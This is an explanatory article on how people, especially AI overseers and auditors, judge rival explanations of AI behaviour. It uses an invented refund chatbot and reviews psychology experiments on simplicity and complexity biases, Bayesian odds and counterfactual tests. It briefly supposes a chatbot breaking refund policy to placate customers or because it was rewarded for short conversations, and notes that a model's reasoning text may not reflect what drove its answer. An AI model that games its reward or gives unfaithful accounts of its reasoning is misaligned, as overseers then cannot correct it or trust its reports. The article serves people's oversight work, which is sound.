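# How people judge explanations of AI behaviour, and which biases mislead audits

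## What does it mean to judge an explanation of AI behaviour?

An explanation of AI behaviour is an account of why an AI system did what it did, such as why a chatbot gave a certain reply or why a diagnostic tool flagged a certain scan. Developers train a neural network on large amounts of data, and nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following. So when a system misbehaves, people can usually offer several explanations, and somebody has to decide which one to believe before deciding what to fix.

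An overseer is a person who checks an AI system's behaviour and can act on what they find. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. The overseers it describes include a radiologist who corrects one faulty AI-generated report, a system designer who watches for slow drift over many cases and retrains the model, and a hospital compliance officer who orders retraining based on patient reports. An auditor is an overseer carrying out a planned investigation.

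*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, and treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another that they expected, and a good answer identifies what made the difference. Most of that research concerns how people explain everyday events and each other's behaviour, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation.

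### The refund chatbot

The running example is an invented shop with a support chatbot whose policy allows refunds within thirty days of purchase. For some weeks the chatbot has granted refunds it should refuse. An overseer reads the transcripts and notices that many of the customers who got these refunds were angry.

Explanation A is that the chatbot learned in training to placate angry customers. The rival explanation is that the chatbot misreads the dates in the policy (B) and that its developers rewarded it for short conversations (C), since a refund ends a conversation sooner than a refusal does. A root cause is a cause that the explanation leaves unexplained. Explanation A has one root cause and the rival has two.

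The choice of explanation matters because it determines what the shop's engineers change. Suppose that B and C are true but the shop believes A. Its engineers retrain the chatbot to stand firm when customers get angry. Calm customers who ask too late still get their money, because the chatbot still misreads the dates, and angry customers with a valid claim may now be refused. Suppose instead that A is true but the shop believes B and C. The engineers reformat the dates and change the reward, and anyone who shouts still gets a refund. In both cases the shop has paid for a repair that leaves the fault in place, and it may stop looking for the cause.

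### What overseers have in front of them

Overseers receive explanations of a model's behaviour in four main forms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes how two of them work.

One kind of explanation is a list of influential inputs, often shown as a text with the important words highlighted. A common method is to delete or mask one word at a time and measure how much the model's output changes. For the chatbot, the list might rank "furious" and "3 April" highest. Sun points out that scores for single words miss words that matter only in combination. In the refund case, the date in the customer's message and the time limit in the policy are an obvious candidate for such a combination.

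Another is the model's reasoning text, which it writes step by step before its answer. The chatbot might write that the purchase falls within the thirty days, so a refund is due. This is the easiest form to read, and it looks like direct evidence for B, but it may not match what drove the answer.

Researchers with access to the model itself can also explain its behaviour by tracing which components pass which information to which others. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes between reproducing a model's outputs and matching the steps by which the model reaches them. This distinction applies well beyond mechanistic interpretability, because outputs alone do not establish the steps that produced them. If every customer who asked too late was also angry, the explanations "the model refunds angry customers" and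 "the model misread the date" would predict the same refunds.

The remaining form is a hypothesis about what in training produced the behaviour. A and C are both of this kind, while B concerns how the chatbot handles a request. The other forms do not identify a cause in training on their own. A highlighted "furious" fits explanation A but does not show where the habit came from. Highlighting helps even less with C, since a reward for brevity need not correspond to any word in the conversation.

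### Correct and plausible

A correct explanation names what caused the behaviour, while a plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it is correct. The distinction comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which calls an explanation "faithful" if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. It is an opinion paper and reports no experiment, but its argument is hard to refute.

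Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of that prediction. The judge assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but wrong explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would at least be wary of one that looked wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation of a model is correct by inspecting it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation, so people's ratings measure plausibility. Better decisions with an explanation don't show that it is correct either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their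 task, although every highlight gives a false account of the model. Researchers can still test explanations in experiments where they build the cause of a behaviour into the model and so know the correct answer beforehand.

They also want correctness to come in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. In the refund case, if B and C both contribute, an explanation that names only B is partly correct. It is better than A, but a shop that acts on it may still have a problem.

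Overseers who choose the wrong explanation can make random errors or share a bias. Suppose twenty auditors investigate the chatbot independently, B and C are the true causes, and ten auditors get it wrong. If some of the ten leave out C while others add a third cause that is not there, their errors are random, and pooling the twenty reports will help. If all ten name only one cause, the group has a bias because its errors run in one direction. Hiring another twenty auditors will not correct this bias and will only make the wrong answer look better supported.

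People may tend to favour explanations with fewer causes (a simplicity preference) or with more causes (a complexity preference). Neither preference is necessarily a bias. If systems mostly fail for one reason at a time, for example, a simplicity preference might serve overseers well.

### The counterfactual test

The standard way to find out whether A is true is a counterfactual test, in which the overseer removes or changes the supposed cause and sees whether the behaviour changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to David Hume and then to the philosopher David Lewis, who thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference". In Lewis's analysis, an event that happened depends causally on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one. He later added a version for events that involve chance,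 in which the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. An overseer of a chatbot needs this later version because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one conversation is weak evidence.

To test A, the overseer takes two hundred late refund requests from angry customers and rewrites them in calm language, without changing the dates or anything else. The chatbot answers both sets. If A fully explains the chatbot's behaviour, the refund rate should drop sharply on the calm set.

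The same logic works inside a model. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A researcher records how one component responds to the words "The managers", inserts that response while the model is processing "The manager", and checks whether the model now leans towards "are" instead of "is". Neural networks suit such tests unusually well because researchers can set any part to any value and run the model again. Causes in training are harder to test. To test C properly, the developers would have to train a second copy of the chatbot without the reward for short conversations.

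The main complication is that a real cause can fail the test. Philosophers often illustrate this with a forest fire, in which an arsonist drops a match and lightning also strikes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) separates two versions. If the fire needs both the match and the lightning, removing either one prevents it, so both pass the test. If either is enough, neither passes, because the other would still burn the forest. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains that only removing both would then prevent the fire.

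The chatbot example so far doesn't settle which version applies to B and C. Suppose either is enough to cause the refunds. A misread date makes the chatbot think a refund is due, and even when it reads the date correctly, it grants the refund to keep the conversation short. The overseer fixes the dates, sees the refunds continue, and rules out B. The developers train a copy without the reward, see the refunds continue, and rule out C. If nobody has tested A as carefully, the overseer ends up believing A, the only explanation that is false, even though both tests were sound as far as they went.

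*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar, well-studied case in GPT-2-small, a small language model from 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to somebody, the model should continue with "Mary". Three components help write that name into the output. Removing them changes the model's margin in favour of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, or about 11 per cent, because eight backup components take over. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

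Backup components differ from the causes in the forest fire example because they lie dormant until the main components fail. Philosophers call this preemption, as when a second assassin holds fire on seeing the first one shoot. Mueller, writing in 2024, knew of no confirmed case in large language models where several causes were active at once and each was enough alone. He noted that causes in a network more often add up, so each has a measurable effect. It is therefore uncertain how often overseers will meet such cases. But the two possible results of a counterfactual test clearly deserve different weight. If removing a suspected cause changes the behaviour, and the overseer has changed nothing else, that is strong evidence for the cause. If the behaviour stays the same, the cause may be absent or something else may be producing the behaviour in its place, and telling which requires a test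 that removes several causes together.

### Finding causes and choosing which to mention

Causal inference means working out which causal story is true, while causal selection means choosing which of several known causes to cite as the explanation. *Plural Causes*, a psychology paper, treats these as quite separate problems and also uses the forest fire example. People say that lightning caused the fire and leave out the oxygen in the air. They know the fire needed both, but they cite the cause they think is worth mentioning.

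In the refund case, deciding between A and the rival is causal inference. Once the overseer has established B and C, deciding what to put in a one-line report to the shop's manager is causal selection, and "it misreads the dates" could be a reasonable line. Miller describes a parallel difference in how people drop causes. They may discount a cause, coming to doubt that it played a part because another candidate looks stronger, or they may push it into the background, still believing it played a part but finding it irrelevant to the question.

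When reading the research, it is easy to confuse choosing which causes to mention with judging which explanation is true. Miller reports that in everyday explanations, which are not about AI, people rarely expect to hear every cause and are good at picking out one or two. This does not show that people who are unsure what happened will believe a one-cause story over a two-cause story. An experiment in which participants know all the causes cannot show that either, even if they strongly prefer to name only one. The confusion also matters in practice, because a manager who reads "it misreads the dates" as a complete diagnosis will fix the dates but leave the reward alone, and the refunds will continue.

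### How far should evidence move an overseer?

For causal inference there is a standard to compare people's judgements against. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the odds between two explanations after a piece of evidence has come in:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other, before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

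Suppose the overseer starts out thinking A is three times as probable as B and C together, so the prior odds are 3 to 1. In the test with the calm messages, the refund rate hardly drops. If A were true, this result would be surprising, with a probability of perhaps 0.1 to allow for some irritation surviving the rewriting. If B and C were true, it would be expected, with a probability of, say, 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.8, or 1/8, so the posterior odds are 3 × 1/8, or 3 to 8. If these are the only explanations, the probability of A has fallen from 75 per cent to about 27 per cent.

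The numbers are made up, and real overseers will seldom have good ones. The rule still helps them separate their initial reasons for believing an explanation from the support that new evidence gives it, which are easy to confuse. An overseer may have good reasons to think A more probable from the start, for instance because the same developer's earlier chatbots gave in to angry customers. Those reasons belong in the prior odds. But if most people who ask for a late refund are angry anyway, angry transcripts are equally likely under both explanations, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Reading fifty more of them would make A feel more convincing, but it should not change the odds.

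## Why do people often prefer one cause to several?

An overseer with no figures on how often chatbots go wrong may start comparing explanation A with its two-cause rival by counting causes. Many people do this, and initially favour the explanation with fewer causes. The evidence for this simplicity preference comes from psychology experiments about invented diseases, faulty clocks and similar puzzles. None of the experiments below involved explanations of AI behaviour, so applying them to the refund chatbot is an extrapolation.

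When people prefer one cause to several, it is hard to tell whether they do so because it is simpler or because it is more probable. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, describes an earlier experiment about a woman who feels tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. People thought it more probable that she was pregnant than that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had caught a virus. They may have been right, because those three things rarely happen to one person at the same time. Someone who cared only about probability would have given the same answer. To detect a preference for fewer causes in itself, an experimenter has to know how probable each explanation is and make the simpler one less probable.

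### One disease or two

Lombrozo studied the preference for a single cause using invented diseases and symptoms, so that participants could not rely on medical knowledge. Participants played a doctor on the planet Zorg, home to 750 aliens, and had to explain why an alien called Treda had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, a Humel infection causes only the spots, and nothing else causes either symptom. Participants picked the "most satisfying explanation" from a list of single diseases and pairs of diseases.

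The first experiment had 48 students. Some were told nothing about how common the diseases were, and 96 per cent of them chose a single disease, Tritchet's syndrome, over the pair. The others chose between two diseases that each caused both symptoms, one present in about 50 aliens and the other in about 73, and 92 per cent picked the more common one. So people care about probability as well as simplicity. Lombrozo asked the students who had chosen the single disease why they did so. Of these, 17 per cent mentioned simplicity, 39 per cent said that one disease was enough to account for the symptoms, and another 39 per cent said that one disease was more likely than two. The last reason is good if all three diseases are rare.

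In the second experiment, therefore, all 144 students learned how common each disease was. Lombrozo divided them into eight groups of 18. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50 of the 750 aliens, while the frequencies of the other two diseases varied from group to group. In one group, Morad's disease and the Humel infection affected 268 and 280 aliens. The two explanations then had these probabilities:

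Tritchet's syndrome: 50/750 = 6.7 per cent

Morad's disease and a Humel infection: (268/750) × (280/750) = 13.3 per cent

About 143 of the 750 aliens have both of Treda's symptoms. Of those, 50 have Tritchet's syndrome and 100 have both of the other diseases. Seven aliens are in both counts because they have all three diseases. The pair of diseases is therefore twice as probable as Tritchet's syndrome, but 67 per cent of the students in this group chose Tritchet's syndrome.

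Across the eight groups, 71 per cent chose the single disease. The share fell as the pair became more probable, but 39 per cent still chose the single disease when the pair was ten times as probable.

Multiplying the two frequencies is correct only if having one disease doesn't change the chance of having the other. To check whether people would assume this, Lombrozo asked another twenty students whether someone with one disease was more or less likely to have a second, and they split evenly. The check is weak because the question didn't offer "no difference" as an answer, but it gives no sign that students generally believed the diseases exclude each other.

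### How strong is the preference?

Bayes' rule can be used to measure this preference. Both explanations always produce both symptoms, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds depend only on how common the diseases are. In the group with 268 and 280 cases, the odds of one disease against two are 1 to 2. People could depart from these odds by giving the frequencies too little weight, or by weighing them properly but starting out in favour of the single disease.

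Lombrozo fitted a curve to the choices of all eight groups to separate the two. She found no clear evidence that people gave the frequencies too little weight. She did find a head start, by a factor of about 4, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. Applied to the 1:2 group, this gives:

4 × 1/2 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1 for the single disease

Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of two thirds, so the fitted bias predicts that about 67 per cent will choose the single disease, as they did. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Lombrozo used the same choices to estimate the factor. The groups for which she gives exact percentages show how rough the fit is:

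| Odds, one disease to two | Predicted without bias | Predicted with fourfold bias | Chose one disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

In a group of 18, one student's answer changes the percentage by more than five points, so most of these gaps mean little. But in every group where the pair was more probable, the observed share is far above the share we would expect without bias.

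The predictions also assume probability matching, meaning that a group divides its choices in proportion to the odds. At odds of 1 to 2, a third of an unbiased group would then choose the single disease, but a person who always picked the more probable explanation would never choose it. The fourfold figure therefore summarises how a group divided, and individuals may differ a great deal. Some students may have done the multiplication while others ignored the frequencies.

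Seventeen of the 144 students gave reasons suggesting that they had misread the puzzle, for example by thinking that a disease which "never causes purple spots" must prevent them. Leaving these students out hardly changes the result.

Lombrozo asked for the most satisfying explanation, and people can find an explanation satisfying without thinking it true. But about half the students in the second experiment said they chose their explanation because it was more probable, and some of them had chosen the less probable one. This suggests that the preference for one cause affects what people infer about causes, as well as which explanations they like.

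### Which causes count

In these puzzles, nothing explains why an alien has a disease, so every disease is a root cause. Causes in real systems often explain one another, which makes "fewer causes" ambiguous. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, asked whether people count every cause an explanation names or only its root causes.

In an online study, some participants got a puzzle in which two diseases together produce an alien's symptoms. The alien can catch the two separately, or get both from a third disease. The explanation that includes the third disease has three causes but only one root cause, while the explanation without it has two causes, both of them root causes. If people counted every cause, they should have preferred the explanation with two, but 83 per cent chose the one with three. Other participants got a puzzle in which one disease produces the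 symptoms and may itself come from another disease. Both explanations then have a single root cause, and people divided almost evenly, with 44 per cent choosing the longer chain. Both results are what we would expect if people count root causes.

This experiment included only 36 people after exclusions and gave no frequencies, so participants may have guessed that two diseases seldom occur together by chance. A larger experiment, with 291 people, addressed this by showing participants 120 aliens with markers for the combination of diseases each one had, so they did not need to multiply anything. They still favoured the explanation with one root cause more than the frequencies justified. The extra advantage they gave it was a little over 2 to 1, smaller than in Lombrozo's second experiment. In the chain puzzle, where the explanations had the same number of root causes, people followed the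 frequencies closely.

In the refund chatbot case, an engineer might propose that a rushed software migration both garbled the dates in the policy and introduced the reward for short conversations. This explanation adds a cause to B and C, but it has only one root cause, so people will like it better if Pacer and Lombrozo's results carry over. It might well be true, but the engineer is claiming more than an overseer who says only that B and C are both present and leaves their origin open. The engineer's explanation therefore cannot be the more probable of the two, and the claim about the migration needs its own evidence.

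Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people care about strong root causes because knowing one helps them predict several effects, and changing it can change them all. They tested this with a fictional alien disease that could cause two others, varying how reliably it did so. In one condition, 18 of the 19 aliens with the root disease also had both of the others, and in another only 18 of 39 did. In every condition, twice as many aliens had the two diseases without the root disease as had all three, so the relative odds of the two explanations stayed the same. People chose the explanation with one root cause more often when the link was strong, which fits the idea that they value such explanations partly for what they could do with them. That usefulness is a reason to look for a common root cause, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

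In all four of these experiments, Pacer and Lombrozo excluded roughly half the people they recruited for failing checks on whether they had read the instructions properly. The results were very similar when they relaxed the checks and included some of these people, but the findings may still describe careful readers better than hurried ones.

### How a chosen explanation changes what people remember

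Pacer and Lombrozo showed people a series of cases because Lombrozo had already found something odd using that method. In her third experiment, 108 students saw 75 aliens tested for each disease, a few at a time, for two seconds per screen. They explained Treda's symptoms, then estimated how common the diseases were. Their choices resembled those in the written version, and 41 per cent still chose the single disease when the pair was ten times as probable.

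Tritchet's syndrome affected 6.7 per cent of the aliens on screen. When the pair was twice as probable, students who chose the pair estimated 8 per cent on average, while those who chose Tritchet's syndrome estimated 19 per cent. When the pair was ten times as probable, the estimates were 10 and 29 per cent. The second gap alone could be chance, but the difference is clear when the two conditions are taken together. The same students did not misjudge the other two diseases in this way, so they were not just bad at estimating.

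Perhaps they had chosen the disease because they had already overestimated its frequency. Pacer and Lombrozo tested this with 168 people, some of whom explained the symptoms before estimating the frequencies and some afterwards. Among people who chose the explanation with one root cause when the frequencies did not favour it, those who explained first misremembered the frequencies more in its favour, so committing to an explanation had changed what they remembered seeing.

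If overseers behave similarly, this is worse than a fixed head start of four to one, which enough evidence can overcome. An overseer who settles on A after reading a few transcripts, and later recalls more angry customers than there were, will treat the inflated number as new support for A.

### Causes that people leave open

"Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" can mean that Treda has that disease and perhaps others, or that disease alone. Of the fifty aliens with Tritchet's syndrome in the 1:2 group, only about 20 have nothing else, because the other two diseases are so common. About 93 have both of those but not Tritchet's. So if each explanation excludes any disease it doesn't mention, the odds of the single disease against the pair fall from 1:2 to nearly 1:5. Lombrozo used the first reading, which is more favourable to students who chose the single disease.

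Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, argue that this ambiguity is one source of the preference. They think people consider only the causes that an explanation says are present and leave the rest open, even when the explanation says that the rest are absent. To see why this matters, suppose that A, B and C are independent, that each is present with probability p, and that either A alone or B and C together would certainly produce the effects. The four relevant probabilities are:

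A, leaving B and C open: p

B and C, leaving A open: p²

A, not B or C: p(1 − p)²

B and C, not A: p²(1 − p)

Suppose each cause has probability p. People who ignore whether the other causes are present will favour a single cause whatever the value of p, because multiplying p by itself makes it smaller. People who also factor in the probability that the other causes are absent will favour a single cause only when p is below one half.

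| Probability of each cause | A, rest open | B and C, rest open | A, not B or C | B and C, not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.063 | 0.147 |

When causes are rare, the single-cause explanation is nine times as probable as the two-cause one if absent causes are counted, so people who ignore absences still choose correctly. When causes are common, "A, not B or C" requires two common causes to be absent, while "B and C, not A" requires only one. The two-cause explanation is then more than twice as probable, and people who ignore absences will choose the wrong one.

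Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested this on 291 people with puzzles such as one about old museum clocks that run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause only the first, and a winding malfunction causes only the second. The one-cause and two-cause explanations both stated which causes were absent. Each fault was present in either 20 or 80 per cent of the clocks. Because these rates add up to 100 per cent, people who took the absent causes into account should have favoured one cause at 20 per cent and two causes, just as strongly, at 80 per cent.

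On average, people favoured one cause even when the faults were common. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favour one cause, the average was 1.84 when the faults were rare and 1.13 when they were common. Of the 96 people in this part of the study whose answers fitted a classification, 43 per cent favoured one cause throughout, and only 14 per cent switched as they should have. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo also asked people how common they really thought such faults were. The answers did not predict their choices, so the preference probably did not arise because people doubted that four in five old clocks have misplaced spring-plugs and relied on their own beliefs instead.

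Other influences that favour one cause could produce the same averages, so the more direct evidence comes from making the absent causes harder to ignore. In one version of a second study, a factory has used exactly four ounces of machine oil. Machine A takes four ounces, and machines B and C take two each. Refilling all three would have used eight ounces, so anyone who proposes machine A also has to think about B and C. Such changes reduced the bias towards one cause. In a third study, describing an absence as a cause with its own effect also reduced the bias.

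Explanations of a chatbot's faults usually leave open whether there were other causes. "It placates angry customers" could be true whether or not the chatbot also misreads dates or its developers rewarded short conversations. An overseer who compares it with "it misreads the dates and its developers rewarded short conversations" is therefore comparing a vague claim with a more specific one. The vague claim's advantage disappears once somebody asks whether placating customers is supposed to be the only cause.

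### Is it the number of causes or the effort?

Lombrozo's fourth experiment was an early sign that the number of causes might not fully explain the preference either. It used the frequencies from the 2:3 group, in which 61 per cent had chosen the single disease. Some students also learned how many aliens had each pair of diseases, including the roughly 73 with the pair that would explain Treda's symptoms. They could directly compare 73 with the 50 who had the single disease, and only 17 per cent chose the single disease as the explanation. Other students had only the original information but were asked for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one. Of these, 46 per cent chose the single disease, which is not reliably different from 61 per cent in groups this small.

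So people stopped preferring a single cause when somebody did the multiplication for them. Most students in the second experiment could do it themselves, since 69 per cent solved a similar problem on the next page, but whether they solved it had little relation to which explanation they chose. They may not have realised that the puzzle required multiplication.

*Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) examined the effect of difficulty more closely. In the first study, 233 people read puzzles like the one about Treda, but without any frequencies. Some rated how probable each explanation was, and others rated how satisfying it was. All of them also estimated how common the diseases were and how reliably they caused the symptoms. In the second study, another 233 people were given those estimates as facts. Even after statistical adjustment for these quantities, people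 in the first study rated the one-disease explanation about 28 points more probable on a 100-point scale. In the second study, where people had less to work out, the gap was only about 13 points. The gap in satisfaction ratings hardly changed, at 28 points in the first study and 24 in the second. People seem to use simplicity in place of a hard probability judgement, and also to like simple explanations for reasons unrelated to probability.

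The preprint *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* questions whether the number of causes matters at all. In its experiments, the bias towards one cause vanished when the two-cause explanation had a more accessible description, and also after people had seen several similar puzzles. The number of causes stayed the same throughout, so if people were penalising each extra cause, better wording should not have removed the penalty. The preprint concludes that people may prefer explanations that are easier to process, and that explanations with fewer causes are often easier.

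The preprint also disputes where the bias arises. Lombrozo had described it as a higher prior probability for simple explanations. According to the preprint, people's estimates of prior probability instead favour several causes, because they make arithmetic mistakes. The 2022 figures offer slight support for this. People there thought on average that 33 per cent of aliens had the single disease and 23 per cent had the pair. If the diseases were equally common and independent, the average for the pair should have been about 18 per cent, allowing for how widely people's answers varied. But when Vrantsidis and Lombrozo used clock puzzles and asked about clocks in general, before any fault had appeared, people still did not favour two common causes over one. These results are hard to reconcile, and the bias may well arise at different points in different tasks.

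Lombrozo describes a study by David Lagnado in which twenty computer science graduates followed the probabilities and showed no preference for simpler explanations. Lagnado had told them how probable the pair of causes was, and each of them saw the same problem with several different sets of numbers. Lombrozo thought this made it obvious what the experiment was about. The same objection applies to the preprint's result on repetition, because practice makes a puzzle easier to process but also makes it easier to guess which feature the experimenter keeps changing. The preprint's result on wording is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

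The effort account can probably accommodate Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments, even though people in them preferred an explanation with three causes to one with two. The two-cause explanation began by saying that Treda did not have the deeper disease and had developed the others independently. A negative statement followed by a coincidence may be harder to take in than a chain of causes, even a longer one.

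The evidence as a whole suggests that effort plays a large role, though other researchers still need to replicate the result on wording. The difference would matter to overseers. If people penalise explanations for having more causes, a correct two-cause explanation of the chatbot starts at a disadvantage however well it is written. If they penalise explanations that take more effort to understand, a clear but false explanation with two causes could beat a true but badly written one with a single cause.

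### When one cause is the better bet

Preferring one cause is often sensible. If each fault is present in one chatbot in ten, a single fault is nine times as probable as the rival pair, so an overseer with no other evidence should start with the single fault. Statisticians also favour simple hypotheses because elaborate ones can fit chance patterns in the data. An overseer who finds a separate cause for every small cluster among twenty bad refunds will explain all twenty, but those causes may not explain the next hundred well.

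This second argument supports less than it seems to. Both explanations predict Treda's symptoms exactly, so there is no random variation to fit, and only the frequencies of the diseases can show which explanation is more likely. Lombrozo also points out that scientists usually apply the principle to kinds of thing, whereas people solving her puzzles judge whether known causes are present in a particular case. A rule against inventing new diseases has little bearing on whether a patient has two existing ones.

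Simplicity can also serve as a rule of thumb for people who cannot work out the probabilities. In the 2022 studies, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people relied on it more when the probabilities were harder to calculate. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, a preprint with 766 participants, states a similar conclusion in its title. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes research that instead traces the preference to a general liking for efficiency, since people also rated simpler ways of reaching a goal as faster and more effective. Whatever people use simplicity for, whether it makes them more accurate depends on how common the causes are.

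The preference becomes an error when people know how probable the explanations are and still give extra weight to having fewer causes. The frequencies on Zorg already reflect the fact that two diseases must occur together, so giving the single disease a fourfold advantage as well counts the same consideration twice. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a set of experiments with 1,312 participants, merely calling an explanation the "simplest" also biased people's decisions beyond what the frequencies justified. The labels "most complex" and "most unifying" had no reliable effect of this kind. The "simplest" label had less effect when the explanations were more familiar and less mathematical.

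Suppose the shop's overseer has records from earlier investigations of similar chatbots. One in ten placated angry customers (A), half misread dates (B), and four in ten had a reward for short conversations (C), each independently of the others. The probability of A without B or C is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the probability of B and C without A is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. If these are the only explanations considered and they fit the transcripts equally well, the odds are 6 to 1 against A, and its probability is about 14 per cent. An overseer who multiplies the odds of A by four because it is a single cause will put its probability at 40 per cent.

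## When do people prefer explanations with several causes?

Outside puzzles like the one about Treda, people often prefer explanations that name more causes. This complexity preference appears in experiments about real events, games of chance and a computer program that monitors ships and weather. That program is the only AI system in the experiments below, so applying most of these findings to the refund chatbot is again an extrapolation.

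Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, describe a 2017 experiment by Zemla and colleagues that used real-life questions, such as why China's population was not falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations. Another was that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine. People preferred a third answer that combined the other two. In a companion study, Zemla and colleagues collected explanations from Reddit and similar sites and found that people thought the more complex ones were better.

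In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) review this work and note that longer explanations also got higher ratings, as did those whose writer seemed to be an expert. The joined answer about China was longer than either of its parts, so length may account for some of its appeal. Zemla and colleagues thought people wanted enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. On Zorg, one disease was enough, because Tritchet's syndrome always produced both symptoms.

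### Complex explanations for complex events

Lim and Oppenheimer suspected that the difference came from the events being explained. An alien's two symptoms are simpler to explain than the population of China. They proposed that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. As a first check, they asked new participants how complex Zemla's questions were. The questions that seemed more complex were the ones Zemla's participants had thought needed more complex answers.

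Their own experiments used invented news about a university, a company, a baseball team and an employee. In the first experiment, some of the 286 participants read one fact, such as that the university had entered a top-twenty list, and others read three. On a nine-point scale, people rated the complexity they expected of a satisfying explanation at 4.95 for one fact and 5.59 for three. A similar difference appeared when everyone read two facts but some people got a mixture of good and bad news, so the length of the story did not fully explain the effect.

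These results suggest that people like elaborate explanations, especially of complicated events, but they are only loose evidence about whether people like extra causes. When 201 people wrote their own explanations, they used about 31 words for the three-fact stories and 26 for the one-fact stories, and independent raters judged the explanations of the three-fact stories more complex. The average number of causes did not differ reliably (1.29 versus 1.26). Another 523 people then rated their satisfaction with a sample of these explanations. For each extra point of complexity on the raters' ten-point scale, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points for three-fact stories and 0.24 points for one-fact stories. The rise for one-fact stories would be surprising if people strictly wanted an explanation to be as complex as the event. The explanations in this sample named one or two causes however complex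 they seemed, and those that seemed more complex described their causes in greater depth.

### Probable beforehand, or a good account afterwards

An explanation can be improbable beforehand and still account very well for what happened. Suppose a plane has crashed because either its landing system failed or its wings and engine both failed. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the landing system. Investigators then learn that black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. Suppose that a crash with smoke would follow a landing-system failure only once in 10,000 cases, but would be certain if the wings and engine had failed. The posterior odds are:

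1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10, or 10 to 1 for the two-cause explanation

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) give this example in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*. They point out that people rarely have such figures, and propose that people use the number of causes to estimate both quantities. Explanations with fewer causes seem more probable before considering the evidence, while those with more causes seem to account for the evidence better. They call these two rules of thumb opponent heuristics because they pull in opposite directions.

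Their first study put the two questions to separate groups, with 71 people in total after exclusions. In one of the puzzles, a Yewlie infection can give an elf both feverish muffets and wrinkled ears, while two other diseases can each cause one of these symptoms. One group judged whether an elf picked at random was more likely to have only the infection or the other two diseases. The other group judged whether an elf with only the infection or an elf with the other two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms. On a scale from −5 (favouring one disease) to 5 (favouring two), the first group favoured one disease on average (−2.19) and the second group favoured two (1.41).

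The puzzle included no information about how reliably each disease causes its symptoms. People may have guessed that a disease with a single symptom causes it more reliably, but otherwise the second group could judge only by the number of diseases.

If this account is right, people should lean towards one cause most strongly when every cause always produces its effects, because extra causes cannot improve a fit that is already perfect. Johnson and colleagues tested this on 66 people with versions of the Treda puzzle. When the diseases always caused their symptoms, the average was −3.81. When the two single-symptom diseases caused theirs 90, 80 or 70 per cent of the time, it was −3.00, −2.50 and −2.48 respectively. To keep the comparison fair, the single disease caused both symptoms about as often as the other two would together. In the 90 per cent version, for example, it did so 80 per cent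 of the time, close to the 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9) for the other two.

People might instead have preferred the pair because it came with the bigger numbers, 90 against 80. Johnson and colleagues reply that this gap doubles from 10 points in the 90 per cent version to 20 in the 70 per cent version, yet the preference hardly changed. A further experiment replaced the percentages with words, telling people that diseases "always" or "sometimes" caused their symptoms. People gave the one-disease explanation an average probability of 68 per cent with "always" and 63 per cent with "sometimes". If "sometimes" means the same for every disease, that probability should have risen, because an explanation with several diseases requires each of them to produce its symptoms.

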